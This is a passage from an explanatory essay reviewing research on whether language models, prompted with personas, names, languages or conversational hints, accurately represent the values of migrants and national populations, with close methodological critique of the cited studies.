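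Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP) is the cultural divergence between countries in the simulated answers, divided by the divergence in the real ones. At 100 per cent, the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones. A lower figure indicates that the model flattens the differences between countries, and a higher figure indicates that it exaggerates them into caricature.

Chae and colleagues tested four fairly small open-weight models. Their values test asked six World Values Survey questions about respect for authority, happiness, trust, abortion, petitions and national pride, and covered Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. A second test used a 50-item personality questionnaire in three of these countries. For each country, each model played 300 people with each of three types of prompt. The short prompt used Tao and colleagues' wording, again with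 the same country as birthplace and residence, so these results concern national populations, not migrants. The medium prompt contained a character profile that a model had expanded from one line. The detailed prompt listed about thirty attributes, from income and religion to exercise habits. The table gives CDP on the values test.

| Model | Short country prompt | Character profile | Detailed persona |
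|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 289% | 99% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 461% | 68% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 439% | 61% | 27% |
| Llama-2-13B | 184% | 44% | 14% |

Across both tests, the short prompt exaggerated the differences between countries (184 to 501 per cent of the human level), and the detailed personas shrank them (14 to 59 per cent). Yet the detailed personas often did best on ordinary fidelity measures, which compare each simulated country with the real one. They had the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real answers in six of the eight combinations of model and test, although they flattened the differences between countries most in all eight.

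An experiment with altered survey data helps to explain this. The researchers took the real answers to the values questions and moved each country's distribution a fifth of the way towards the average of the six. CDP fell to 62 per cent, but the error on the ordinary measure was less than half a per cent of the typical error in the models' simulations. Erasing the differences between countries altogether produced an error only 9.3 per cent as large as the typical one. The differences between real countries are so small compared with the models' other errors that a model could lose them entirely with little effect on its score. The problem is probably worse for migrants, whose answers tend to fall between those of two countries and so differ even less from either.

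The percentages overstate the exaggeration because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the differences. When the researchers increased each country's deviation from the average by half, CDP rose to 254 per cent. A CDP of 439 per cent therefore means the differences are about twice their real size.

A more serious limitation is that CDP doesn't capture the direction of differences between groups. If a model gave Kenyans the Germans' answers and Germans the Kenyans', CDP would still be 100 per cent. It also wouldn't work well if we simply added Turkish Germans as a third group beside Turkey and Germany. A model that reduced them to Turkey would move their answers closer to Turkey's and further from Germany's, which might change the overall figure very little. We'd need to compare each pair of groups separately.

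The design of the prompts may also explain part of the result. The researchers drew the attributes in the detailed personas from a fixed list without regard to country, so simulated Kenyans and simulated Germans were equally likely to be devout. Some of the flattening may therefore come from the personas rather than the models, as Chae and colleagues acknowledge. The short prompt could instead exaggerate the differences between countries. All 300 simulated people from a country got the same description, and if their answers cluster together, the countries' distributions will overlap less than in reality, even if their averages are no further apart.

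In August 2023, Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak had GPT-4 answer a short personality questionnaire 1,000 times as Americans and 1,000 times as South Koreans (*Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, 2025). The real American average for conscientiousness was 1.38 points higher than the Korean one, while the simulated gap was only 1.00. But the simulated people within each country varied far less than real ones, so the gap measured in standard deviations was larger in the simulation, at 1.10 compared with 0.56. The simulated gap was smaller than the real one in points on four of the five traits, and larger in standard deviations on four of the five.

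A model can understate the differences within a group while exaggerating the differences between groups. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, Smith (2026) describes how simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and also made some opinions look nearly universal. A study that reports only within-group variation or only between-group differences can easily give the wrong impression.

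### Knowledge or stereotype?

A model could match the position and spread of a group's survey answers and still be repeating a stereotype, if the stereotype is accurate. Agreement with a survey therefore can't show whether the model has learned about the group itself or about other people's beliefs about it.

People's stereotype of their own culture's personality can be almost unrelated to the measured traits of its members. Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005), in *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales. They compared these descriptions with personality tests on which people had rated themselves or someone they knew well. Individual raters agreed only modestly, but the averages for each culture were very stable, so people in a culture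 seem to share a stereotype of themselves. The median correlation between stereotyped and measured traits was only .04.

The stereotypes also exaggerated differences between cultures. On a standardised scale, people's descriptions put the typical German-speaking Swiss 28 points above the typical Indonesian for conscientiousness. When people rated someone they knew, the largest gap between any two cultures was 8 points.

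*Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, a later review, gives a similar example. Canadians' description of the typical Canadian is virtually the opposite of Americans' description of the typical American, but when people in each country rated a compatriot they knew well, the average profiles didn't differ. According to *National character stereotypes mirror language use*, a study of Canadian and American tweets, the stereotypes resemble how people in the two countries write. A model might therefore learn a national stereotype from what Canadians and Americans write, even if nothing in its training data describes that stereotype.

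Niszczota and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from such research. GPT-4 reproduced the direction of all five differences between Americans and South Koreans. They argue that stereotypes, which are often inaccurate, would not have helped it do so, but I don't find this convincing.

Koreans scored lower on every trait, so the single belief that Koreans rate themselves modestly could have produced all five results. Some stereotypes are also accurate. Terracciano and colleagues point out that beliefs about how men and women differ broadly match the results of personality tests, and beliefs about a country's values may be more accurate than beliefs about its personality.

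Researchers can separate knowledge from stereotype by choosing questions on which migrants' own answers differ from the stereotype. They would need a third set of answers, from people asked to guess what Turkish Germans think, and could then check whether the model's answers are closer to those guesses or to Turkish Germans' own answers. Surveys of migrants suggest individualism and gender equality as topics. Bangladeshi migrants in London scored at least as high on individualism as their British neighbours, and Muslims in the West had closed most of the gap with their host societies on gender equality. A model that relied on the stereotype would probably get both wrong.

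### The limits of survey data on migrants

All of these comparisons need answers from real migrants, and there are seldom enough. If the 5.5 in the worked example came from 60 women, its standard error would be 2.4 / √60, or about 0.31 points. Dividing by the four-point gap between the countries gives a standard error of about 0.08 for the position. This ignores the errors in O and R, which are much smaller because national samples usually exceed a thousand people. The 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.47 to 0.78, so we couldn't rule out that the women were exactly halfway between the two countries. Halving the standard error would take 240 women.

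Researchers often deal with small samples by merging countries of origin. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of language models and European values, uses the 50,116 respondents of the European Social Survey's eleventh round. It sorts people with a foreign-born parent into Western, Non-Western and Mixed backgrounds. It counts Turkey as Non-Western, so the father in Cologne and his daughter would both be in the same category as people whose families came from Vietnam or Nigeria. Such a category may show whether a model does worse for people with a migration background in general, but it has no single country of origin, and so no O from which to calculate a position.

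The language of the interview is another difficulty. The average for Turkey comes from interviews in Turkish, and the average for Germany from interviews in German. If the daughter answers in German, the language alone might move her answers towards the German average. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* cites research in which people judged the same case of depression differently in English and in Chinese, and reports that language models' judgements shifted in the same way. A researcher who questions a model in English about people interviewed in German or Turkish has therefore changed both the respondent and the language.

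People in different countries may also use the same scale differently. Terracciano and colleagues mention imperfect translation, a tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, and unfamiliarity with rating scales. In the worked example, if people in Turkey answered half a point below their true views, the true O would be 3.5, and the women's position would fall from 0.625 to 0.57 even though their own answers stayed the same.

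Finally, a model may have learned published survey results in training. Doudkin's models declined to recite the tables when asked, but they could still have drawn on the figures. Doudkin also asked the models to estimate what share of the population would choose each option, without simulating anyone. These estimates missed the real figures by 6.27 percentage points on average, compared with 12.39 for the simulated panels that ticked options. Since a model can match published totals without simulating individuals, a match is weak evidence that it can simulate them.

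Results for a single migrant group are a better test because they are less likely to appear in a published table. Researchers can calculate them from individual survey records, although many of those records are also public.

### Giving the model two countries

Tao and colleagues' prompt can test this directly if it gives Turkey as the birthplace and Germany as the residence. A researcher could then compare the model's answers with those of people who moved from Turkey to Germany.

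If a simulated Turkish migrant in Germany answers like a German, the model could be reducing the migrant to the country of residence or just giving its default answer. Also simulating a German who has moved to Turkey distinguishes these explanations. The table shows which country's average the answers would approach if the model's default answer is close to Germany's.

| What the model does | Born in Turkey, living in Germany | Born in Germany, living in Turkey |
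|---|---|---|
| Reduces the person to the country of origin | Turkey | Germany |
| Reduces the person to the country of residence | Germany | Turkey |
| Gives its default answer | Germany | Germany |
| Reacts to the word "Turkey" wherever it appears | Turkey | Turkey |

This part of the test only shows which label the model follows, so it does not need a survey of Germans in Turkey. To find out whether the model is accurate, the researcher has to compare its answers with those of real migrants.

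Researchers should also have the model answer as people in both countries who never moved, because it may use the scale differently from real people. Niszczota and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores were too high for both Americans and Koreans. On the care-home question, for example, a model might average 4 when answering as Turks, 8 as Germans and 5 as Turkish migrants. If the real averages are 3 for Turks and 7 for Germans, the migrants' position is 0.5, which looks like a reasonable blend. Measured against the model's own averages for Turks and Germans, it is 0.25, much closer to Turkey. The first comparison misses this because the model's scores are one point too high for both countries.

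For a fair comparison, each simulated migrant should match a real respondent in age, sex, schooling and length of stay, and should answer in the language of the original interview. The researcher should also remove the words "average human being" from the prompt, which encourage the model to give everyone the same answer. This may not restore the variation, because when Doudkin removed a similar instruction to answer in a "typical and plausible" way, just as many answer options went unchosen.

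A test should also compare the model's error with that of a simple guess. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, had three leading models answer as groups defined by sex, age, education, ethnicity, income and employment in the United States and Canada. The models' answers were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Doudkin found much the same for three small American groups whose figures were unpublished. On average, neither the simulated panels nor the direct estimates were more accurate than the national table. Neither study tested migrants as such. For migrants, the equivalent guesses are the country of origin's average, the country of residence's average and the midpoint between them. If a model is no more accurate than the best of these three, its answers are not evidence that it has any information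 about migrants beyond the names of their two countries.

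## Whose values does a model express when the user's background is unstated?

Few people who ask a chatbot for advice begin by giving their birthplace and country of residence. The daughter in Cologne could easily describe her father's forgetfulness without mentioning Turkey. The model would then give its default answer, unless it inferred her family's origin from something else, such as her language, her first name or a dish she likes to cook.

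The default usually resembles Western opinion, as Tao and colleagues found with OpenAI's older models. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), which studied the internal features that respond to different cultures, also found that models default overwhelmingly to English-speaking cultures and only weakly to Egypt, South Korea or Turkey. Building a model for one country doesn't necessarily change this. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) describes a writing experiment in which some Indian participants got suggestions from GPT-4o and others from Sarvam-M, an Indian model. When the text called for a food or a public figure, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were non-Indian, such as pizza or Oprah Winfrey, much like GPT-4o's.

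The default may also vary with the subject. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, asked models about food, clothing and customs without describing the user, and the suggestions came disproportionately from the United States, Turkey, China and Italy. Turkey was a weak default in the other study, but the results needn't conflict, because a model could suggest Turkish food to everyone and still give everyone American advice about family duties.

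### Whom the default suits in Europe

Even if a model's default values are Western, they may match those of some people in a Western country better than others. *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, by Maria-Louisa Wightman, Guillaume Bied and Tijl De Bie of Ghent University, tested this using the European Social Survey, whose respondents it sorts by broad migrant background. The researchers put 47 of the survey's questions to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The questions cover trust, gender equality, gay rights, climate change and the 21 character descriptions that Rudnev used. The researchers asked each question 20 times in English, with no persona or information about the user, and kept each model's most frequent answer. They then compared these answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel,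 leaving out the eight questions that at least one model had refused every time.

For one person, one model and one question, the alignment score is:

score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

If the daughter chose 2 on a five-point question and the model chose 4, the score would be 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A person's score is the average over the questions, and a group's score is the average over its members. The researchers subtracted each model's average score for the whole sample from its score for the group, then averaged the differences over the ten models. A negative figure means that the group's answers are, on average, further from the models' answers than the whole sample's answers are.

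The researchers determined migration background from where people and their parents were born. Someone born in the country to two parents also born there has no migration background. Anyone with a foreign-born parent is categorized by where their foreign-born parents came from. "Western" covers the EU, its close partners, the United Kingdom, the Balkans, most of eastern Europe, and English-speaking countries such as Australia, but not Russia or Turkey. If the survey had no birthplace for the parents of someone born abroad, the researchers used that person's own birthplace.

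Someone in Germany with one Turkish and one German parent therefore counts as non-Western, just as the daughter does. Luttmer and Singhal's estimates, though uncertain, suggest that having two parents from the same country may make a difference. Any children the daughter had with a man born in Germany would count as having no migration background.

People with a Western migrant background scored above average and those with a non-Western migrant background scored below average, but the gap was very small. The last column of the table shows the size of each difference on a five-point question.

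| Comparison | Difference in score | On a five-point question |
|---|---|---|
| Between migrant backgrounds | 0.0068 | 0.03 points |
| People who don't feel part of the ethnic majority, below average by | 0.01 | 0.05 points |
| Muslims, below average by | 0.035 | 0.18 points |
| Best-off and worst-off by how people feel about their household income | 0.0385 | 0.19 points |
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.0896 | 0.45 points |

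The gap of 0.0068 doesn't show that models represent migrants almost as well as everyone else. The non-Western category is very broad, and it mixes the effect of people's background with that of the country they live in. Many people born in Russia live in the Baltic countries, some of which had among the lowest scores, while many from the Middle East live in Sweden, which had the highest. The gap isn't adjusted for country of residence, so it could be smaller or larger than the gap between people living in the same country.

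Whether people felt part of the ethnic majority mattered more than where their parents were born, and religion mattered even more. The researchers suggest that religious people score lower because some hold conservative views on gender and gay rights, while most of the models support equality on these questions or refuse to answer. The result for Muslims can't be read as a result for migrants, because the survey also covers Bulgaria and Montenegro, where Muslim communities are centuries old.

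A weakness of the score is that a model can do well by choosing answers in the middle of the scale, which can't be very far from anyone's. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, at 0.745, and was one of two models that tended to choose the midpoint. The researchers checked whether such habits could explain their main findings and concluded that they couldn't, although they may account for part of the pattern.

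Country of residence alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation in individuals' scores, depending on the model. Adding 15 social characteristics, including religion, education and income, raised this to between 28 and 43 per cent. So even knowing all this about the daughter, we couldn't predict very well how close the default would be to her views. For most models, country mattered much less when the researchers used only the 21 character descriptions, perhaps because the other questions reflect national politics and media more directly.

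Because the models weren't given a persona, the study can't show whether they reduce migrants to a single country. It also has no answers from people in Turkey or Morocco, so we can't tell from a low score for a migrant group whether the models' default answers are closer to those of the country of residence or the country of origin. The study doesn't separate migrants from their children either, as the "generations" in its results are age groups.

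### When language is the only clue

The daughter might write to the chatbot in Turkish. Most researchers who test models in several languages treat each language as standing for a country. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, for example, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) assumed that a prompt in Danish came from a Dane. They told six models, three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o) and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down their responses. The prompts were in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese and named no country. For each topic, the researchers calculated the share of imaginary people in favour and measured how well these shares tracked real opinion in the United States and in the countries where people speak the language natively.

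In English, all six models were closer to American opinion than to opinion across the English-speaking countries. Five of the six showed the same American lean in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. So writing in Dutch didn't reliably bring out Dutch opinion, even though most Dutch speakers live in one country.

None of the models matched any of these populations well. Their best correlations with real opinion were around 0.4, while most pairs of the real countries correlated with each other at 0.7 or more, on a slightly different measure. These models are now old, but a newer model that treated the Portuguese language as a sign of Portugal's values would still be wrong about Brazilians, and it might be wrong about a Portuguese family that has lived in Luxembourg for forty years.

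Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that a model could express different values when asked the same question in Chinese and in English, while its answers within one language were fairly consistent. To know whether a model is responding to the language or to the country it suggests, a researcher has to vary the two separately.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas to three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one dilemma, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents struggle at home. For each of nine countries, the user wrote in the country's main language without naming the country, in that language with the sentence "I am from [country]", and in English with the same sentence. An English version with no country served as the American baseline. This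 produced 840 answers in nine languages (the abstract counts seven). Two other models rated each piece of advice from 1, strongly collectivist, to 5, strongly individualist.

The baseline averaged 4.23. The table shows five of the nine countries. Each country's figures are averages of 30 answers, so small differences mean little.

| Country | Main language, country not named | Main language, country named | English, country named |
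|---|---|---|---|
| India (Hindi) | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Nigeria (English throughout) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| All nine countries | 3.94 | 3.74 | 3.71 |

Naming the country usually made the advice more collectivist. Nigeria is the cleanest comparison because the language stayed the same, and adding one sentence that named the country lowered the rating by about 0.4. Writing in Spanish without naming a country had a modest effect, and mentioning Mexico lowered the rating by another half a point. Writing in Hindi without naming a country lowered the rating about as much as naming India in an English prompt. A woman in London who writes in Hindi might therefore get the advice a model would give someone in India, while a Spanish speaker in Chicago would get advice closer to the default. Jeripity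 Venkata mentions Hindi's formal style and the machine translation of the prompts, either of which could explain part of the Hindi effect.

When prompts named the same country, the language they were written in affected the models differently. Using the country's own language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice became 0.09 points more individualist, though this change could be due to chance. That shift was still about two thirds the size of Gemini's, so Jeripity Venkata's conclusion that GPT-5.4 responds only to the stated country is too strong. It seems safer to say that all three effects were small compared with the effect of naming a country.

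Knowing the user's country doesn't seem to have swayed the ratings much, at least in the one case the audit lets us check. The models doing the rating were given each user's country, so they might have rated any advice to a Nigerian as collectivist. But the Nigerian prompts that named no country were identical to the American baseline, and the two sets of answers got similar average ratings, 4.17 and 4.23.

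The audit's main finding is less secure. It reports that the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than the values people in the same countries expressed in the World Values Survey. To make this comparison, Jeripity Venkata converted each country's average on a related survey question to the same 1-to-5 scale. On attitudes to authority, the result is exactly 1.00 for China and 5.00 for Mexico. The audit explains such figures as averages at the very end of the question's scale, but an average can only fall there if every respondent in the country gave the same answer, so something probably went wrong in the conversion.

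Japan was the only country where the models seemed too collectivist. Its converted value is 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas, so no advice on those dilemmas could have counted as too individualist. This problem doesn't affect the comparisons between prompts, which don't use the survey.

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether a model that answers in English "as a native speaker" of another language gives the same advice as one that writes in that language. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an online forum, and covered twelve languages besides English, including Turkish and German. In one test, the model had to recommend confronting the other person, withdrawing, or taking a less direct route such as mediation. In English without a persona, the models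 recommended confrontation 34.1 per cent of the time. The native-speaker persona lowered this to 32.3 per cent, and writing in the other language lowered it to 28.8 per cent, about three times as large a change.

The advice written in the other language also gave more help with planning what to say and anticipating the response. The differences in direction largely held when the researchers kept only the questions with the most accurate translations. However, they had no advice from real speakers for comparison, so they could not determine which method is more faithful. Durmus and colleagues found a similar mismatch between a model's answers to a question in Turkish and to one in English about Turkey. The "native speaker of Turkish" persona also doesn't specify where the speaker lives, which could be Cologne.

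In all of these experiments, the language matched the country. The two don't match for people who use a heritage language, one they learned from their family but that isn't the main language where they live. If the daughter writes in Turkish from Cologne, the model may treat her as someone in Turkey, or the language may barely affect its advice. The audit suggests that this depends on the model and the language, and she has no easy way to tell which has happened. Adding that she lives in Germany might help, because stating a country had a stronger effect than language, but the audit never tested a user who wrote in one country's language while living in another.

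If she writes in German, the model can't tell from her language where her parents came from. It will probably give her the same advice as her neighbour with four German grandparents, which may or may not suit her. A model that gave her one answer in Turkish and another in German wouldn't necessarily be wrong, because people who switch between cultural frames may do the same. But it would imitate them accurately only if its answers changed the way real bilingual people's answers do, and none of these studies made that comparison.

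Many bilingual people also mix languages within a conversation or even a sentence, which linguists call code-switching or code-mixing. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, a research survey by Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), reports that models' answers to mixed-language text tend to become less grammatical and less accurate, and that their safety behaviour gets worse. These are problems with quality, so they don't show whether advice in reply to a mixed message would lean towards one country's norms. But if the daughter wrote to the chatbot the way she talks to her sister, she might get a worse answer regardless of whose values it reflected.

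### What a name gives away

A chatbot often has the user's name, because people sign the emails they want it to correct or because it stored the name from an earlier conversation. Pawar and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that the user's name was the most common item in its chatbot's memory. Their own experiment used 900 popular first names, 30 from each of 30 countries. They told each model "My name is" followed by a name, asked for suggestions about food, clothing or customs, and had another model judge whether the answer presumed a particular culture. To isolate the effect of the name, they subtracted the rate at which answers presumed that culture when no name was given.

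Names raised the average rate of such answers from 0.1 to 5 per cent for clothing and from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent for traditions. The effect was much larger for some countries, including Japan and Korea, at 20 to 35 per cent. A model that responds this way to a Korean name would presumably do so whether the user lived in Seoul or had grandparents who left Korea for Los Angeles, since it has no other information about the user.

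Names that several countries share usually led to suggestions from one or two of them. For "Maria", 11.5 per cent of answers leaned towards Mexico and 0.8 per cent towards Portugal, so a Portuguese Maria would be about fourteen times as likely to get Mexican suggestions as Portuguese ones. For "Fabio", the figures were 14.6 per cent for Italy and 1.1 per cent for Switzerland. Answers for "Ali" leaned most often towards Turkey (7.3 per cent), followed by Iran, Morocco and Egypt.

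Pawar and colleagues mention immigrants, diaspora communities and multicultural families as people whose names may suggest a culture they didn't grow up in. The paper's method can't identify a good answer for these people because it assigns each name to countries and each country to one culture. Most answers made no assumption about the user's culture. A model that suggests a Turkish breakfast to someone called Ali may still express no particular values about how he should treat his father.

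Some names suggest two backgrounds. In *Name of Thrones*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025) had GPT-4o-mini predict pupils' maths scores from their names alone, including names that combined a typically White American first name with a Chinese, Indian, Thai or Hispanic surname. For boys, the average prediction was 86.1 with a fully Chinese name, 84.0 with a White first name and a Chinese surname, and 81.2 with a fully White name. The average for the mixed names was a little over two fifths of the way from the fully Chinese average to the fully White one, much as migrants' values often fall between those of two countries.

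The girls' results don't fit this pattern. The model predicted an average of 87.1 for girls with mixed names, higher than for those with fully Chinese names (86.8) or fully White ones (85.0). The experiment measured one small model's biases about ability and doesn't show what the pupils value. Still, at least some of the predictions depended on both parts of a name, so a model doesn't always treat a mixed cue as if it came from a single group.

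### Hints in the conversation

Users also reveal things about themselves without meaning to. When a model infers a user's background from such hints and adapts to it, researchers call this implicit personalisation. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied it with 14,000 artificial conversations and three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The simulated users introduced themselves, with or without stating an identity, and then sent six messages about food, drinks, hobbies or personality. In some conversations, the messages matched a stereotype. For instance, a user might say that miso soup was their favourite food and ask what else to try.

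The researchers examined the models' internal states with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise how a model represents the user. The probe classified Gemma's user as Asian in 7.4 per cent of conversations after neutral topics and in 98.8 per cent after stereotypically Asian ones. For Llama, the figures were zero and 24.6 per cent.

When the user asked "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group, but the assumption could still affect other answers. After a conversation of this kind, Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture" and filled it with Korean street food and K-pop. Asking a chatbot directly is therefore a poor way to find out what it has assumed.

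A stated identity didn't always override stereotypical hints. When users introduced themselves as White and then mentioned stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe on Gemma favoured the stereotyped group over the stated one. Llama and OLMo were more resistant, except on gender. The conversations were made up entirely of stereotypes, unlike most real ones, and the groups were American racial categories rather than nationalities.

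The experiment's design is also a problem for people with a mixed cultural identity. The researchers treat a mismatch between the introduction and the hints as a conflict, and they want the model to follow the introduction. That makes sense if the hints are only stereotypes. But if the daughter said she was German and then asked for her grandmother's recipe for stuffed vine leaves, both pieces of information would be accurate. Because the probe assigns each user to one group, it couldn't detect a model that took both into account.

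In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether different cues to a user's group have the same effect on a model's answers. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. They signalled that an American user was Black or White through a first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and for some Black users through African American Vernacular English, a dialect. For each request, they measured how much the answer differed from the one the model gave without the cue.

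How the prompt signalled a group mattered more than which group it was. With the same type of cue, the changes for Black and White users had an average correlation of 0.98. For the same group with different cues, the correlation was only 0.66. Dialect was the most unusual cue, correlating at about 0.49 with the others. Some of the similarity within each type of cue may come from adding extra text to the prompt, though. It's also reassuring that Black and White users got similar answers, because the researchers had chosen questions on which race should make no difference, whereas two users might reasonably want different advice on caring for an ageing parent.

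Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six types of cue across seven models in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. They found stronger agreement between cues overall, but the choice of cue could still change a study's conclusions about bias. Neither comparison focused on migrants, but the same problem is likely to arise with them. For example, a researcher who signals a Turkish background by calling the user Ali could easily reach a different conclusion from one whose prompt says "my parents came from Turkey".

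## What happens when a prompt says that a person is a migrant?

When a prompt states a person's background, the model doesn't have to guess it from a name or language. No published study seems to have tried the two-country test described earlier, in which a model answers as someone born in Turkey and living in Germany. Chae and colleagues, like Tao and colleagues, gave each persona only one country, and the studies that mention migration leave out the country of origin. The available evidence therefore comes from experiments on related questions.

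*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) comes closest to mixing two countries in one prompt. It gave Chinese and American models the World Values Survey and a questionnaire on moral views, varying the language of the prompt and the nationality of the person the model played. Overall, the answers were closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's. Prompting in Chinese reduced that lean, as did telling the model it was from China. On the World Values Survey, a persona also seemed to work better when the language matched it. However, a persona "from China" questioned in English could be an emigrant in Boston or someone living in Beijing, and the study compared the answers with national populations rather than migrants.

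An older experiment suggests how naming a second country in a prompt might lead a model to misrepresent a migrant. *I Am Not Them* (2024) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama cultural personas in six languages and measured how far they agreed with individualist and collectivist values. With a persona, the models agreed slightly more with the set of values that matched it and disagreed substantially with the other set. A model that treats holding one set as rejecting the other couldn't represent the Bangladeshi migrants in London, who held both.

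*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) also tests ethnic and religious labels, comparing personas such as "Chinese, Buddhist" with survey respondents who fit the description. Such labels can apply to people in more than one country, but they don't indicate whether anyone in the family migrated.

### What the profiles leave out

Four recent studies did include migration in their prompts. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) had two small models answer the European Social Survey in place of its respondents. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Lin, Wang and Iyengar, 2025) did something similar with the World Values Survey. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) used the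 American part of the World Values Survey and an American election study. The table shows what each kind of profile would contain for the father in Cologne and his daughter.

| Study | The father | The daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Lives in Germany, born elsewhere | Lives in Germany, born there |
| Zhong and colleagues | Europe, immigrant | Europe, not an immigrant |
| Lin and colleagues | Lives in Germany, first generation, language spoken at home | Lives in Germany, second generation, language spoken at home |
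| Kumagae and Kaneko (if they lived in the United States) | Immigrant | Born in the country |

None of these profiles would mention Turkey. Wang lists country of birth among the profile's facts, but found that no profile named any country once the sentence about residence was removed. The country-of-birth entry can therefore only have recorded whether the person was born where they live. Zhong and colleagues list only a continent and whether the person is an immigrant. However, one model answer they quote mentions Serbia, so some prompts may have named the country of residence.

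Only Lin and colleagues use family migration to distinguish the daughter from a neighbour with four German grandparents. Their profiles also give the language spoken at home, so the profile of a father who speaks Turkish would come close to describing someone with two countries. However, they wanted to estimate the size of a simulator's errors across many survey questions, and they compared the average answer of 200 simulated people with the average of all the real ones. Errors about migrants largely disappear in such an average. Suppose a tenth of the people were migrants and the model's answers for them were off by 0.5 on the study's scale from −1 to 1, a quarter of its length. If everyone else's average was exactly right, the overall average would be off by only 0.05. The squared error, which the study measures, would be 0.0025.

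### Naming the country of residence

Wang measured how much each part of a profile contributes. Each full profile contained 20 facts about one person, and there were 685 people from each of 30 countries. Two small models from 2024, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered 42 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, religion, gay rights and well-being. For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the model's 30 country averages and the real ones. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of averages rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

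When the profile contained only gender, age and year of birth, Qwen's median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country of residence raised it to 0.52, and it was just as high with the country alone. With the full profile, it was only 0.44.

Wang tested ten groups of facts, one of which covered migration and citizenship. On the 29 questions whose scales run in the same direction as their wording, naming the country improved the correlation by 0.73, on a transformed scale that makes such differences comparable. Union membership and internet use brought the next largest improvement, 0.09, so migration and citizenship added at most that much. Two identical runs typically differed by 0.079, so any benefit from the migration and citizenship facts was hard to tell from noise.

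This test couldn't show whether the model ignores migration. Most people in every country were born there, so the line about birthplace is the same for most profiles, and even a model that understood migrants perfectly would gain very little from it. The averages that Lin and colleagues compared have the same limitation. The test does show that a country label strongly affects these two models, which is a reason to worry about prompts that give only one country.

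The label didn't make the model accurate either. Wang predicted each country's answers from the average of its regional neighbours, without using a language model. These predictions were closer than the model's to the real averages on 41 of the 42 questions, with a typical error of 5.6 per cent of the scale's length, compared with 18 per cent for the model.

### One country's label on another country's people

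Wang also gave every simulated person the wrong country. A profile with the age, schooling and job of a Finnish respondent might begin with a sentence about living in Portugal. On the same 29 questions, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 when the prompt named the right country, 0.40 when it named none and 0.34 when it named a wrong one. Since naming a wrong country gave a lower correlation than naming none, the model reacts to which country the prompt names.

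If the model simply followed the label, though, the mislabelled people should have matched the country named in their profile about as well as correctly labelled people match theirs, but they fell far short of 0.56. Their answers matched the named country only 0.012 better than the real one, with a margin of error that easily includes zero. The other facts in the profile still gave clues to the real country, since a simple classifier could identify that country from them 28.7 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 per cent by guessing. The conflicting signals seem to have led the model to give answers that matched neither country very well.

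A migrant's profile can also contain signals from two countries, so something similar might happen in that case. But this was not a test of migrants, because none of the mislabelled people had moved anywhere and there is no real group whose answers theirs should match.

### Numbers without words

The other 13 questions have scales that run against their wording. For example, on the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, 1 means strong agreement and 5 strong disagreement. Real respondents see these labels on a card, but Wang's main prompt gave the model only the range of numbers, and the model apparently treated a higher number as more agreement. Its answers to this question had a correlation of −0.82 with the real country averages, close to a complete reversal. The model ranked countries backwards on 11 questions, ten of which were among these 13.

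Labeling both ends of the scale in words removed most of the problem. On 22 questions, 12 of them with reversed scales, Qwen's median correlation rose from about 0.32 with numbers alone to 0.65 with word labels.

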